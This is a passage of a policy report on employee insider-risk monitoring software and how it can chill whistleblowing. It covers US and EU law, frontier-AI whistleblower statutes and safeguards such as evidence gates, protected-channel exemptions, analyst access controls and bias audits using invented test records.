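Employees can find problems that monitoring software is unlikely to detect. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel describes a case in which staff at the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration revealed that the agency had listed active mines in US Pacific territories as "abandoned". This let the agency skip inspections that the law required, and it gave Congress misleading inspection figures. An official entering a false label in a database they use every day looks like someone doing their job, so only a person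 who knew the mines were open could see the problem.

Employees at an Agriculture Department research centre reported that fire suppression systems did not work and there was no running water. At the Bureau of Prisons, a whistleblower's report led to an audit that found the agency had mishandled more than $2.5 million in court-ordered payments by inmates. By then, nearly $70,000 could no longer be collected.

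Most disclosures don't lead to a formal investigation. The Office of Special Counsel closed 2,609 disclosures in fiscal year 2025 and referred 23 to agency heads to investigate. It also sent 49 completed investigation reports to the President and Congress that year, some from earlier referrals. In 30 of those, agencies had confirmed at least part of the allegations. An organisation therefore has to hear many disclosures to get the few that matter, and it can't know in advance which ones it would lose by frightening people out of speaking up.

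Evidence from companies is harder to judge. EQS's *Nearly 40% of Companies Have Experienced Organizational Misconduct* (2025) states that almost half of the companies affected by misconduct uncovered a large share of their financial losses through their whistleblowing system. EQS sells such systems, and companies that run one may be more likely to notice misconduct and to credit the system for finding it. The result still gives employers a reason to count any loss of whistleblowing reports as a drawback of monitoring.

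A rough calculation shows how the reports lost to monitoring might compare with the thieves caught. In the Board's 2010 survey, 11.1% of federal employees had seen illegal or wasteful activity in the past year, and about a third of those told their immediate supervisor. At the same rates, supervisors at a company with 10,000 staff would hear from about 370 people a year. Suppose that monitoring silenced a tenth of them, or 37 people, and caught five thieves the company would otherwise have missed. For the company to benefit overall, catching a thief would have to be worth more than seven average reports, even before the expense of software and analysts.

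The answer depends heavily on the tenth and the five thieves, which are both invented figures. A chip designer whose main asset is a secret might accept the trade-off. At a hospital or a maker of infusion pumps, a single lost report could lead to deaths.

Retaliation also has direct financial costs. Besides the $600,000 settlement with the chief financial officer, the Office of Special Counsel lists one of $322,000 with an official who had reported nepotism and another of more than $160,000 in damages and legal fees. The office chose to highlight these cases as successes, so the settlements are probably larger than is typical.

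Silence can also make insider threats harder to find, because finding them depends partly on colleagues reporting what they notice. Someone who has watched a colleague lose her job after reporting a safety fault may hesitate to tell the security team about other concerns.

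## What does the law forbid, and where are the gaps?

US law leaves employers fairly free to monitor and score their staff, and mainly forbids punishing them for protected disclosures. European law applies earlier, because an employer there needs a legal ground to collect the data at all. In both places, rights against a score are of little use to people who don't know they have been scored.

### Permission to watch

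The federal Electronic Communications Privacy Act bars people from intercepting private messages but allows it when one party consents. Employers usually get this consent through a log-on notice or a policy that staff must accept.

An employee's personal accounts outside the employer's systems have stronger protection. Gelman and colleagues describe *Pure Power Boot Camp v. Warrior Fitness Boot Camp*, in which a New York federal court found that opening an employee's personal email without authorisation violated the Stored Communications Act. The court also kept the emails out of the lawsuit. But screen-recording software can capture personal emails that an employee opens at work, as the FDA's did, and a log-on notice makes this monitoring much harder to challenge.

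New York, Connecticut and Delaware require employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring. A Maine law enacted in 2026 also requires employers to disclose monitoring in job interviews and lets employees refuse access to their personal accounts. Gelman and colleagues write that California requires no notice to employees, but the state's consumer privacy act has covered staff data since 2023, so employers large enough to be covered must explain what they collect and why. Such notices can be very general, so a company can say that it monitors email for security without revealing that angry words raise an employee's risk score.

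The National Labor Relations Act separately protects most private-sector employees who act together to improve their pay or conditions, with or without a union. An employer that spies on them for doing so generally breaks the law. In 2022 the labour board's general counsel proposed presuming that intrusive electronic monitoring was unlawful if it would discourage a reasonable employee from organising, but her successor withdrew the proposal in February 2025. The act excludes supervisors, and it may not protect an engineer who, acting alone, writes to a regulator about patients rather than working conditions.

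Federal agencies have specific guidance on this problem. The White House circulated the Office of Special Counsel's warning, Lerner's *Agency Monitoring Policies and Confidential Whistleblower Disclosures* (2012), with a note urging agencies not to let their monitoring "interfere with or chill" the use of proper channels. The office updated the guidance in February 2018. According to the Project On Government Oversight's *Insider Threat Programs Could Chill Whistleblowing, Agency Warns*, the update followed the group's own complaints that insider-threat programmes were silencing potential whistleblowers. The Office of Special Counsel's *Policies* page still lists the 2018 memo. Such a memo explains how the office interprets whistleblower law, but it does not stop an agency from running software that records everything.

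In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires employers to have a legal basis for monitoring staff, collect only the data needed for its purpose, and tell staff about the monitoring. Consent is seldom a valid basis, because few employees can freely refuse their employer. Gelman and colleagues report GDPR fines of €35.3 million against H&M for keeping files on employees' private lives and €32 million against Amazon's French warehouse company for tracking workers through their handheld scanners.

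In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an engineer whose employer had read his private messages and dismissed him. It found that the Romanian courts had not properly examined whether he knew how far the monitoring went, why the employer needed it or whether something less intrusive would have worked. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the court accepted hidden cameras over supermarket tills because the employer had good reason to suspect serious theft. An employer with strong evidence against someone may therefore be able to watch that person secretly for a while, but would find it much harder to justify reading a whole workforce's messages in case someone is stealing.

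Staff can also have a say before the software is introduced. In Germany, a works council, which employees elect to represent them, has a right of co-determination over technology that can monitor behaviour or performance. If the council objects, the employer has to negotiate or go to a conciliation board. This is probably the strongest legal power employees have over which indicators the software uses and how it weights them, because the council can bargain about both before the software scores anyone. But employees have this power only where they have elected a council.

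### Permission to score

No general federal law in the United States stops an employer from giving workers risk scores or requires it to tell them their scores. The Fair Credit Reporting Act comes closest. It covers reports that outside companies compile for use in employment decisions, and an employer must normally show someone such a report before acting on it. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau advised that the act could cover algorithmic scores that outside firms produce about workers, but it withdrew this advice in May 2025. The act still applies to background reports, but it does not cover a score that an employer calculates from its own logs, and its rules are looser for investigations of suspected misconduct.

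California has gone further. Employees of businesses covered by its privacy act can request the personal information their employer holds on them, including inferences about their behaviour, which would probably include a risk score. Rules that the state's privacy regulator adopted in 2025 require businesses, from January 2027, to give notice if they use automated technology to make significant decisions about people, such as dismissing or demoting them, and to explain the technology on request. The rules apply only if the technology replaces human judgement or comes close to it, so an employer whose analyst reviews each alert could argue that they don't cover its insider-risk system.

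The GDPR has a similar limit. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One exception is for decisions necessary for a contract, but the person can then ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

Whether a decision counts as automated depends largely on how closely a human reviews it. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), about a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. An employer whose analysts escalate nearly everyone the system ranks highly could have trouble showing that the analysts made the decisions. It is less clear whether automatic restrictions are covered. Suspending someone's account probably affects them significantly, but stopping them from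 printing for a week may not.

Where Article 22 applies, the person can also ask how the system reached its result. The court ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the explanation must be intelligible and that a company can't refuse to give one just by citing trade secrets. A company that claims trade secrets must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

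The EU's AI Act adds two relevant sets of rules, only one of which applies so far. Since February 2025, the act has banned AI that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers only systems that use biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing. According to the European Commission's guidelines, it doesn't cover software that infers mood from the words of an email, so it probably doesn't cover Forcepoint's search for negative sentiment. Nor does the ban stop an employer from using AI to look for anger in the engineer's written complaint.

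The act also treats AI for monitoring and evaluating workers' behaviour as high-risk. Employers will have to inform affected workers and their representatives before using such systems, and assign trained people to oversee the systems. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed them. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, gives the new date as 2 December 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the delay covers employment systems, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the delay the amendment's most consequential change.

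For another year, employees in the EU must rely mainly on the GDPR and national labour law to challenge a risk score. Vendors may also argue that a security product is not a system for monitoring workers, though that would be hard to defend for software that ranks named employees by their behaviour.

### Permission to act on the score

US employers can fire most employees for any reason the law does not specifically forbid. So an employer can usually dismiss someone for a high risk score, even a wrong one, unless the real reason is unlawful.

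Congress has outlawed retaliation sector by sector. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report shareholder fraud, and another statute covers employees of federal contractors and grant recipients. Small differences in wording can decide a case. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the Labor Department dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley complaints, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress amended Sarbanes-Oxley in 2010 to include subsidiaries.

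Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 21F-17 bars anyone from impeding a person who wants to tell the agency about a possible violation, even if the person is never punished. In 2015 the SEC used it against the engineering company KBR, which had required witnesses in internal investigations to sign a statement threatening discipline if they discussed the matter without the legal department's approval. KBR paid $130,000, although the SEC had found no case in which the statement stopped anyone from reporting. An employer that tells a flagged employee to keep an investigation secret could break the same rule if the order has no exception for the SEC. The rule covers only securities violations.

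Federal employees have broader protection. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers disclosures that an employee reasonably believes show lawbreaking, gross waste, abuse of authority or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It also protects employees who refuse an order that would require them to break the law. It mostly doesn't cover simple dissent, because it excludes disagreements about lawful policy decisions. Under a 2017 reform, a supervisor found to have retaliated faces at least a three-day suspension for a first offence and proposed removal for a second. The reform also made it unlawful to open an employee's medical records as part of retaliation. That restriction is relevant to insider-threat hubs because the federal guides list mental health records among their useful sources.

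For someone the software has flagged, the largest gap concerns investigations. The Whistleblower Protection Act forbids retaliatory personnel actions, but in *Sistek v. Department of Veterans Affairs* (2020) a federal appeals court held that a retaliatory investigation is not in itself a personnel action. An employee can recover the costs of such an investigation if it led to a personnel action. If an agency spends six months reading a whistleblower's messages and then closes the file, she may have no claim. The rule therefore leaves out much of what insider-risk systems do to people. A practical argument for it is that agencies could hardly investigate anyone if each inquiry could start a lawsuit.

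The Whistleblower Protection Act does not cover intelligence staff. Separate statutes protect them if they report through approved channels, such as an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee, and forbid agencies from revoking their security clearances in retaliation. Staff enforce these rights mostly through inspectors general and review panels inside the government. Courts have been reluctant to review clearance decisions since the Supreme Court ruled in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that the board hearing federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of those decisions. If an analyst loses her clearance because of a risk score, her career can therefore end without a judge considering whether the score was right.

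The EU's Whistleblower Directive defines retaliation broadly, as any act or omission at work that is prompted by a report and causes, or may cause, unjustified harm. Its examples include bad performance reviews, intimidation and ostracism. An investigation that an employer opens because of a report could fit this definition. But the directive covers only listed areas of EU law, including product safety, public health and, since August 2026, the AI Act. It protects people who report and barely addresses those who refuse to do something but never report it, so these objectors have to rely on national employment law.

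### What a whistleblower must prove

Under many US whistleblower statutes, the employee must first show that her disclosure was a contributing factor in the employer's action against her, though not necessarily the main one. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have done the same without the disclosure. In *Murray v. UBS* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that a whistleblower suing under Sarbanes-Oxley does not have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate.

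This test helps a whistleblower challenge a risk score, because her report could be a contributing factor even if the manager who relied on the score had no wish to retaliate. But she usually also has to prove that the employer knew about her report. Suppose the software raises an engineer's score because she emailed a regulator, and HR suspends her after seeing only the score. Her report contributed to the suspension, yet the employer could argue that nobody knew about it. It is an open question whether a court would count the software's record of the email as the employer's knowledge.

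The employee also needs evidence, and the employer holds nearly all of it. In the United States, she can demand logs, alert settings and analysts' notes once a lawsuit reaches discovery, but she must first know enough to file a plausible complaint. Under the Whistleblower Directive, she has to show only that she made a report and then suffered harm. The employer must then prove that it acted on good grounds unconnected with the report.

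*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives a US example of how hard it is to establish motive. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objections to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague and that the decision was unrelated to her concerns. She denies the discrimination. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and other employees will judge for themselves how risky it is to object.

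### Laws written for AI companies

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of lawbreaking, but an AI system can be dangerous and still legal. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this complaint in an open letter in June 2024, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Several states have since passed laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models, and most of these laws include some protection for staff.

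| Law | Ban on retaliation | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | Yes | Ban in force since 1 October 2026; anonymous channels due by 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | None in the amended act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes | A bill, not yet law |

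California's *SB 53* protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a covered colleague with power to investigate, but the law does not list journalists. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must update the person who reported every month and share the reports every quarter with their officers and directors, except those accused in the report.

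SB 53 uses the contributing-factor test and lets a court order a developer to stop retaliating while the case continues. The judge must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees when deciding whether to issue that order. Few other US laws treat that effect as a harm in its own right.

The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It covers only foreseeable risks that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, and that a worried employee can seldom calculate such a number. All employees, covered or not, can report violations of SB 53 under California's general whistleblower law. But the Labor Commissioner can fine an employer at most $10,000 for retaliation, while other breaches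 of SB 53 can cost a developer $1 million each. The employee's own lawsuit is probably the greater deterrent.

Contractors are not covered employees either, although AI companies often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour. Lawmakers removed them from the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the definition of covered employee may still be wide enough to include security staff, because critical safety incidents include some thefts of model weights. If so, the law could protect the analyst who runs a company's insider-risk system but not an outside tester whom the system flags.

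SB 53 does not mention monitoring. It bars any policy that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure, which might apply to software that blocks her from sending documents to the attorney general. But it does not expressly stop a developer from searching its logs to find out who used the anonymous channel. The Institute for Law & AI notes that an employee who reports in good faith but without reasonable cause may use the channel, yet has no claim under the new section if the company identifies and punishes her.

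Illinois largely copied this model in SB 315. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the governor signed the bill on 6 July 2026. Its anonymous channel, monthly updates and hotline are all already in California's SB 53, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents them as an advance on California. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the Illinois provisions closely track California's and that Connecticut used the same template. SB 315 creates no private right to sue, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. But it extends the state's general Whistleblower Act, which does let employees sue, to good-faith reports of violations.

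New York's original RAISE Act protected employees, contractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended version, signed on 27 March 2026, removed the whole section. Staff there still have the state's general whistleblower law, which the Institute for Law & AI describes as extending to contractors and covering a serious danger to even one person. It is broader than California's in both respects. A contract tester could therefore be better protected in New York than in California, even though only California has a whistleblower provision specific to AI.

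Congress has not settled the matter nationally. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on 15 May 2025. It would protect employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law or certain dangers from AI, provide double back pay, and stop employers from using contracts to waive these rights. PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities* shows the bill in committee, and Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list, did not include it among enacted laws in August. On 2 December, Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, were still urging Congress to act on AI. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

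Gitau and colleagues support the bill but see several weaknesses in it. It would cover a danger only if the company had failed to "appropriately respond", so an employer could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. It would not protect people who refuse unlawful orders or help a colleague make a report. Gitau and colleagues also want courts to presume retaliation if an employer acts against someone within 90 days of a report. That would especially help flagged employees, because timing is often their only evidence.

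Federal action could also weaken the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Whether staff would lose their protections depends on the exceptions in the final text.

### The pump engineer in California and in Germany

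Suppose the engineer works in California. She writes to the FDA, and her copying triggers an alert. The software stops her from printing, an analyst searches her messages, and three weeks later her employer fires her for opening test reports from other projects.

The monitoring was probably lawful if the company had given notice. If she wrote to her lawyer from her work account, those messages may have lost their confidentiality. In *Holmes v. Petrovich Development* (2011), a California appeals court held that an employee's emails to her lawyer were not privileged, because she had sent them on a company computer under a policy that warned of monitoring.

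SB 53 doesn't cover her, since her employer doesn't develop frontier models. No federal whistleblower statute is specific to medical device makers, although one exists for food companies. Sarbanes-Oxley would apply only if her employer were publicly traded and she had reported something like shareholder fraud. Her best protection is California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports to a government agency. The Institute for Law & AI explains that that law protects disclosures of suspected legal violations, but not of danger alone. She would need reasonable cause to believe that releasing the pump would break a rule, such as one on device design and testing. Her claim could be weaker if her letter said only that patients might die and didn't also name the regulation.

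The copying is less damaging to her than it looks. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a person is not liable for giving a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. That immunity does not excuse unlawful access to the files, so her employer would probably focus on how she got the reports rather than where she sent them.

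If she sues, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Its own logs could be decisive. Its explanation looks weak if they show that 40 other engineers opened reports from outside their projects that year and kept their jobs, but she will probably lose if it dismissed everyone who did so.

In Germany, the works council, if there is one, would have had a say before the company installed the software. The engineer could request a copy of the data her employer holds on her, which should include a risk score, though the company may withhold some of it to protect other people. The courts may also limit what the company can use against her. In 2017 the Federal Labour Court refused to let an employer rely on records from keystroke-logging software, because the employer had installed it without a concrete suspicion of a crime or other serious misconduct.

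Her report concerns the safety of a medical device, which the EU directive covers. She would not be liable for obtaining the test reports unless obtaining them was itself a crime, and the company would have to prove that the dismissal had nothing to do with her letter. But she is protected only if she used a channel the law recognises. Germany's main external reporting office is in the Federal Office of Justice, not at the medical-device regulator, so a letter sent only to the regulator could put her protection in doubt. She also has only three weeks to challenge the dismissal in court, while an employer normally has a month to answer a request for data, so she may have to sue before she has seen the score.

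The Californian engineer would probably have no claim if the company had closed the alert without dismissing her. Like the German engineer, she could find out about the alert by requesting her data, provided the state's privacy act covers her employer, but either of them would have to think to ask.

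## Which safeguards could limit the harm, and do they work?

In both California and Germany, the pump engineer can use most of her legal rights only after her employer has flagged her. Employers can act earlier by changing what the software scores and records, and who can see the results. Vendors already sell some tools for this, but there is little evidence from real workplaces about how well they protect anyone.

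### Scoring fewer things

The simplest safeguard is to switch off the indicators that overlap most with dissent, namely negative language, poor performance reviews and contact with the media. This would help the dissenter who writes an angry email and the whistleblower whose manager punished her with a bad review. In the earlier example, the thief ranked above the whistleblower once the employer dropped the signals for mood, contact and privacy tools.

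An employer would want to know how many thieves it would miss as a result. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (Kausar, Muallem and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test on 252 users from the CERT dataset. The full system found 81.4% of the insiders, and 57.6% of the people it flagged were insiders. With all email evidence removed, it still found 81.4% of the insiders, and 57.0% of the people it flagged were insiders.

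The email evidence in that test covered outside recipients and attachments but not mood, so the result doesn't show that sentiment is useless. The data was also simulated, so an email signal could help only if the designers had included one. Still, the test gives some reason to doubt that a detector needs to monitor everyone's email.

People who sell language analysis disagree. Jon Besko of the contractor GDIT told MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, that what employees write is "probably the most valuable" source of data. GDIT and Everfox are jointly selling a product that looks for early signs of dissatisfaction. *Psychological Profiling in Cybersecurity* (2024) offers some academic support for their view, citing a 2018 study that detected malicious insiders from the sentiment of their emails and browsing. But the insiders it detected were those with "extreme or negative emotional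 tendencies", and a method based on such emotions will miss attackers who don't show them.

Dropping sentiment indicators would weaken detection most in cases of sabotage, where anger may be the only sign before the damage. An employer could keep a narrow indicator for explicit threats, which are much rarer than complaints, and drop the general one for negative feeling. The employer might lose less than vendors fear, since the attackers in Shaw's email study did not score higher than employees who only complained. Having fewer indicators could also help analysts. Gelman and colleagues argue that too many low-value alerts can cause analysts to miss important ones, though nobody has tested whether collecting less data would solve this.

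Insider-threat systems should distinguish facts from opinions in personnel records. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) reproduces for AI developers a warning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that using these records in insider-threat programmes could raise "significant concerns for privacy". An employer could keep factual records such as resignation dates and drop performance reviews, which are a manager's opinion. It could then still watch for departing staff who take files, but an annoyed manager could no longer cause the system to start scoring an employee by writing a bad review.

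Without a media-contact indicator, the software would miss an employee who leaks only by talking to a reporter. It could still detect an employee who sends documents to a reporter, because that is a data transfer like any other.

### Requiring evidence of data movement

An employer can also keep weak indicators but not refer anyone to investigators on the basis of those indicators alone. Kausar and colleagues call their version an evidence gate, which confirms an alert only if the person's score exceeds a threshold, at least two types of evidence support the alert, and the combined weight of that evidence is at least 2.5.

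They tested it on 42 simulated users, eight of them malicious, and ran each version of the system on the same ten simulated workplaces.

| Average per run | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious users found | 100% | 84% |
| Confirmed false alarms | 49.3 | 0.2 |
| Simulation steps before the system confirmed a threat | 15.7 | 53.0 |

The gated version also compared people with others in the same role and discounted routine activity, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the gate. The gains were smaller on CERT. Compared with simple threshold rules, the gated system cut false alarms from about 80 a day to six, but it missed nearly a fifth of the insiders. The simple rules had caught them all. More than two in five of the people the gated system flagged were still harmless.

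The delay matters because a thief may finish before the system has enough evidence. Kausar and colleagues suggest immediately blocking the riskiest actions, or asking the user to prove their identity again, and using the gate only when deciding whether to investigate someone. An employer can block a huge upload without judging the person's loyalty. But a block can also stop a whistleblower from keeping her evidence.

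Kausar's gate accepts any two types of evidence. To protect dissent, an employer would have to require one of them to be data movement or, to catch saboteurs, damage to files or systems. The software could then never refer an employee to an investigator only for complaining or refusing an order. It could still refer the pump engineer, because she copied several dozen files. This safeguard therefore protects dissenters and objectors much more than it protects whistleblowers who collect proof.

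### Keeping protected messages out of view

At the FDA, the monitoring software recorded scientists' messages to Congress and to their lawyers because it recorded everything. An employer can reduce this risk by configuring the software to ignore messages to recipients such as inspectors general, regulators, lawyers, unions and reporting hotlines. Everfox advertises "do not collect" policies for its monitoring product and says analysts can use it to minimise or block collection of privileged communications.

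Employers have a selfish reason not to frighten people away from their hotlines, because they may lose their best source of information about fraud. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites older figures in which employees' tips first exposed nearly 40% of frauds, compared with 16.5% for internal audits and 13.4% for management review.

An employer can easily list regulators' addresses as exempt from monitoring, but listing lawyers' addresses is much harder. The engineer's lawyer may work alone, and to have that address added, the engineer would have to tell her employer that she had hired a lawyer. The employer could instead use a classifier to try to recognise legal advice, but the classifier would have to scan the messages that were supposed to be exempt. An independent office could keep the list and accept additions in confidence, so that neither her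 manager nor the security team learned who had asked.

Exempting the engineer's email to the regulator from monitoring isn't enough if the software also records her screen while she writes it. The same problem arises with AI assistants. According to Microsoft (2026), analysts using Purview have been able since mid-2026 to read a user's AI prompts and the replies when the software links them to a risk indicator, and this feature is on by default. If she asked the company's assistant to improve the email, an exemption for the regulator's address would not cover the draft.

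Employers can limit the risk of a thief using an exempt channel, which security staff will raise as an objection, by exempting particular verified recipients rather than whole services. A thief gains little by sending pump designs to the FDA, which already receives manufacturers' trade secrets and must protect them. Exempting private lawyers is riskier because a lawyer could be the thief's accomplice.

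An independent office could deal with much of that risk by checking only metadata (a message's recipient, time and size, but not its content). Suppose 40 of 10,000 employees write to exempt addresses in a year, and two of them send unusually large amounts of data. The office would look into those two cases, and the security team would not learn about the other 38. But even metadata can identify a whistleblower, so this works only if the office can refuse to give managers the names.

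### Who may look at the results

Limits on analysts address a different harm, the use of the system to settle scores. Microsoft and Everfox document such limits, but customers can weaken several of them.

| Control | What it does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudonyms (Microsoft) | Hide names from analysts and investigators by default | An administrator can switch them off, which reveals the names in past matches too |
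| Separate roles (Microsoft) | Keep the people who write policies from opening alerts, and investigators from writing policies | One role group combines all the powers |
| Approval of screen recording (Microsoft) | Lets one role request a recording and another approve it | Members of the combined group can do both |
| Two-person authorisation (Everfox) | Requires a second person for sensitive steps, such as changing a monitoring policy or exporting records | Both people may answer to the same manager |
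| Audit logs (both) | Record what analysts and administrators do | Nobody independent may read them |

When pseudonyms are turned on, an analyst in Purview might see "AnonIS8-988" instead of the engineer's name, with no job title or department. Microsoft says this helps prevent bias and conflicts of interest. That is plausible when the analyst has never heard of her, but the files and messages behind the alert are not anonymous, so an analyst who opened her letter to the regulator would see her signature.

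According to Microsoft, the Triage Agent's dashboard also shows real names for the alerts it prioritises, even when the pseudonym setting is on. For analysts who work from that dashboard, this removes much of the protection against bias that pseudonyms are meant to give. Exports to spreadsheets keep the pseudonyms, but exports to other security systems or to eDiscovery, Microsoft's tool for legal searches, restore the names.

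Pseudonyms offer even less protection against someone who already has a target. Microsoft Purview lets investigators pull up an activity report on a chosen employee without first putting that person under a policy. A manager who wanted material on the engineer would only have to persuade an investigator to look. Christl found that an administrator in Defender for Cloud Apps can also enter a known username to find its encrypted version and investigate from there.

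Separating the roles would help more, because the person who wrote a rule aimed at the engineer could not also investigate the alert it raised. But Microsoft's *Get started with insider risk management* also describes a single group whose members can write policies, investigate people, read their files and export the audit log. Christl quotes Microsoft calling this group "the easiest way to quickly get started" and argues that the advice undermines the company's own privacy model. Even with separate roles, an administrator can let investigators adjust indicators and thresholds as they review alerts.

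A small firm may have only one person who understands the system, so it can't easily divide the work. It could instead pay an outside lawyer or auditor to approve searches of named people. Those searches should be rare enough for the firm to afford this. Everfox's two-person rule does not clearly cover them, since its examples are policy changes and exports.

A second approver is useful only if that person is able to refuse. Suppose each of two people would approve a retaliatory search 30% of the time. If they decide independently, 9% of such searches go ahead (0.3 × 0.3). If the second always follows the first, 30% still do. The second approver should therefore not report to the same executive as the investigator, and neither should report to the manager of the person under investigation.

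One drawback of keeping the engineer's manager out of the decision is that the manager may know the innocent explanation, for example that someone had asked the engineer to compare test reports. An investigator could get the same information by asking a project lead what access the work required, without mentioning an alert, or by asking the engineer herself.

Audit logs can expose misuse afterwards. According to Christl, customers cannot turn off Purview's insider-risk log, and Everfox describes its own as immutable. The FDA had no written authorisation for monitoring Smith, and congressional investigators could not fully establish who had ordered it. A log of the order would have shown them. But a log of clicks doesn't record why an analyst opened a person's record, so an employer would also have to make analysts enter a reason first.

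Christl doubts that employees can trust an organisation to audit itself, and recommends audits by employees' representatives, outside auditors or a department independent of management. These auditors could check, among other things, who can see insider-risk data. Microsoft (2025) announced an option to show summaries of users' insider-risk activity to analysts who use three other security and compliance products. Each product that shows the summaries adds people who could learn that the engineer is under suspicion.

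### Testing the system on thieves and whistleblowers

Most of these controls limit what people do with a flag. An employer also needs to know how often the flags are wrong, and for which employees.

As a first step, an employer could, with little effort, publish how many people its system flags, how many more it would flag at a lower threshold, and what share of alerts analysts dismissed. Microsoft's *Enable analytics in insider risk management* describes a scan that returns grouped results without names, before the customer has set up any policy. In an example screen that Christl reproduces, a scan of 23,000 employees found potential data leaks by 1.3% of them, or about 300 people. Purview can also show the effect of lowering a threshold.

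Those figures would show how many people the system flags, but not how many of them are harmless or how it treats whistleblowers. To find that out, the employer needs test records whose correct labels it already knows. Kausar and colleagues show why some of those records must be hard to classify. They created 2,000 invented emails, and 300 of the harmless ones mentioned suspicious-sounding things, such as approved remote access. A classifier trained on Enron's email, with its threshold adjusted for the new set, flagged 94% of all the messages. Retraining it on examples from the new set largely fixed the problem.

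An audit for whistleblowers could apply the same idea to complete employee records. The auditors would write 200 sets of three invented records. In each set, a thief, a whistleblower and an ordinary colleague have the same job and copy the same number of files at the same hours. The thief sends the files to a competitor. The whistleblower complains to her manager, gets a bad review, consults a lawyer and writes to a regulator. The colleague needs the files for a project.

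The auditors then run all 600 records twice, once with the employer's current settings and once with a reduced version that leaves out sentiment, reviews and media contact. The results below are invented.

| Records | Flagged under current settings | Flagged under reduced settings |
|---|---|---|
| 200 thieves | 170 (85%) | 160 (80%) |
| 200 whistleblowers | 120 (60%) | 50 (25%) |
| 200 ordinary colleagues | 40 (20%) | 40 (20%) |

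The most informative comparison is between whistleblowers and ordinary colleagues, because both groups copied the same files. Under the current settings, the system flags whistleblowers 40 percentage points more often, and only their protected conduct can explain the gap. Under the reduced settings, the gap is five points.

The auditors also need to know whether 200 sets are enough. For matched records, the uncertainty depends on the sets in which the system flagged one person but not the other. Let b be the number in which it flagged only the whistleblower, c the number in which it flagged only the colleague, and n the number of sets. An approximate 95% range for the gap is:

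(b − c) ÷ n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

If b is 90 and c is 10 under the current settings, the gap is between 32 and 48 points, which shows a clear bias. If b is 25 and c is 15 under the reduced settings, the gap is between about −1 and 11 points, so the bias might be gone, or whistleblowers might still face a substantial extra risk. With 800 sets and the same proportions, the range would narrow to between 2 and 8 points, which would show that a small bias remained.

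In a workforce of 10,000 with 10 thieves and 20 whistleblowers, the reduced settings would miss an average of 0.5 more thieves and flag seven fewer whistleblowers. An employer with one extremely valuable secret might reject that trade-off. Employers should at least decide what loss they would accept before they see the results, or they will be tempted to accept any result.

Invented records have the same weakness as other simulations, so people who have advised real whistleblowers should help write them. The vendor should not see the records in advance, or it could tune the product to the test. Auditors could add past cases of employees who later made protected disclosures, with those employees' consent. These cases would be few, but they would show whether the invented whistleblowers were realistic.

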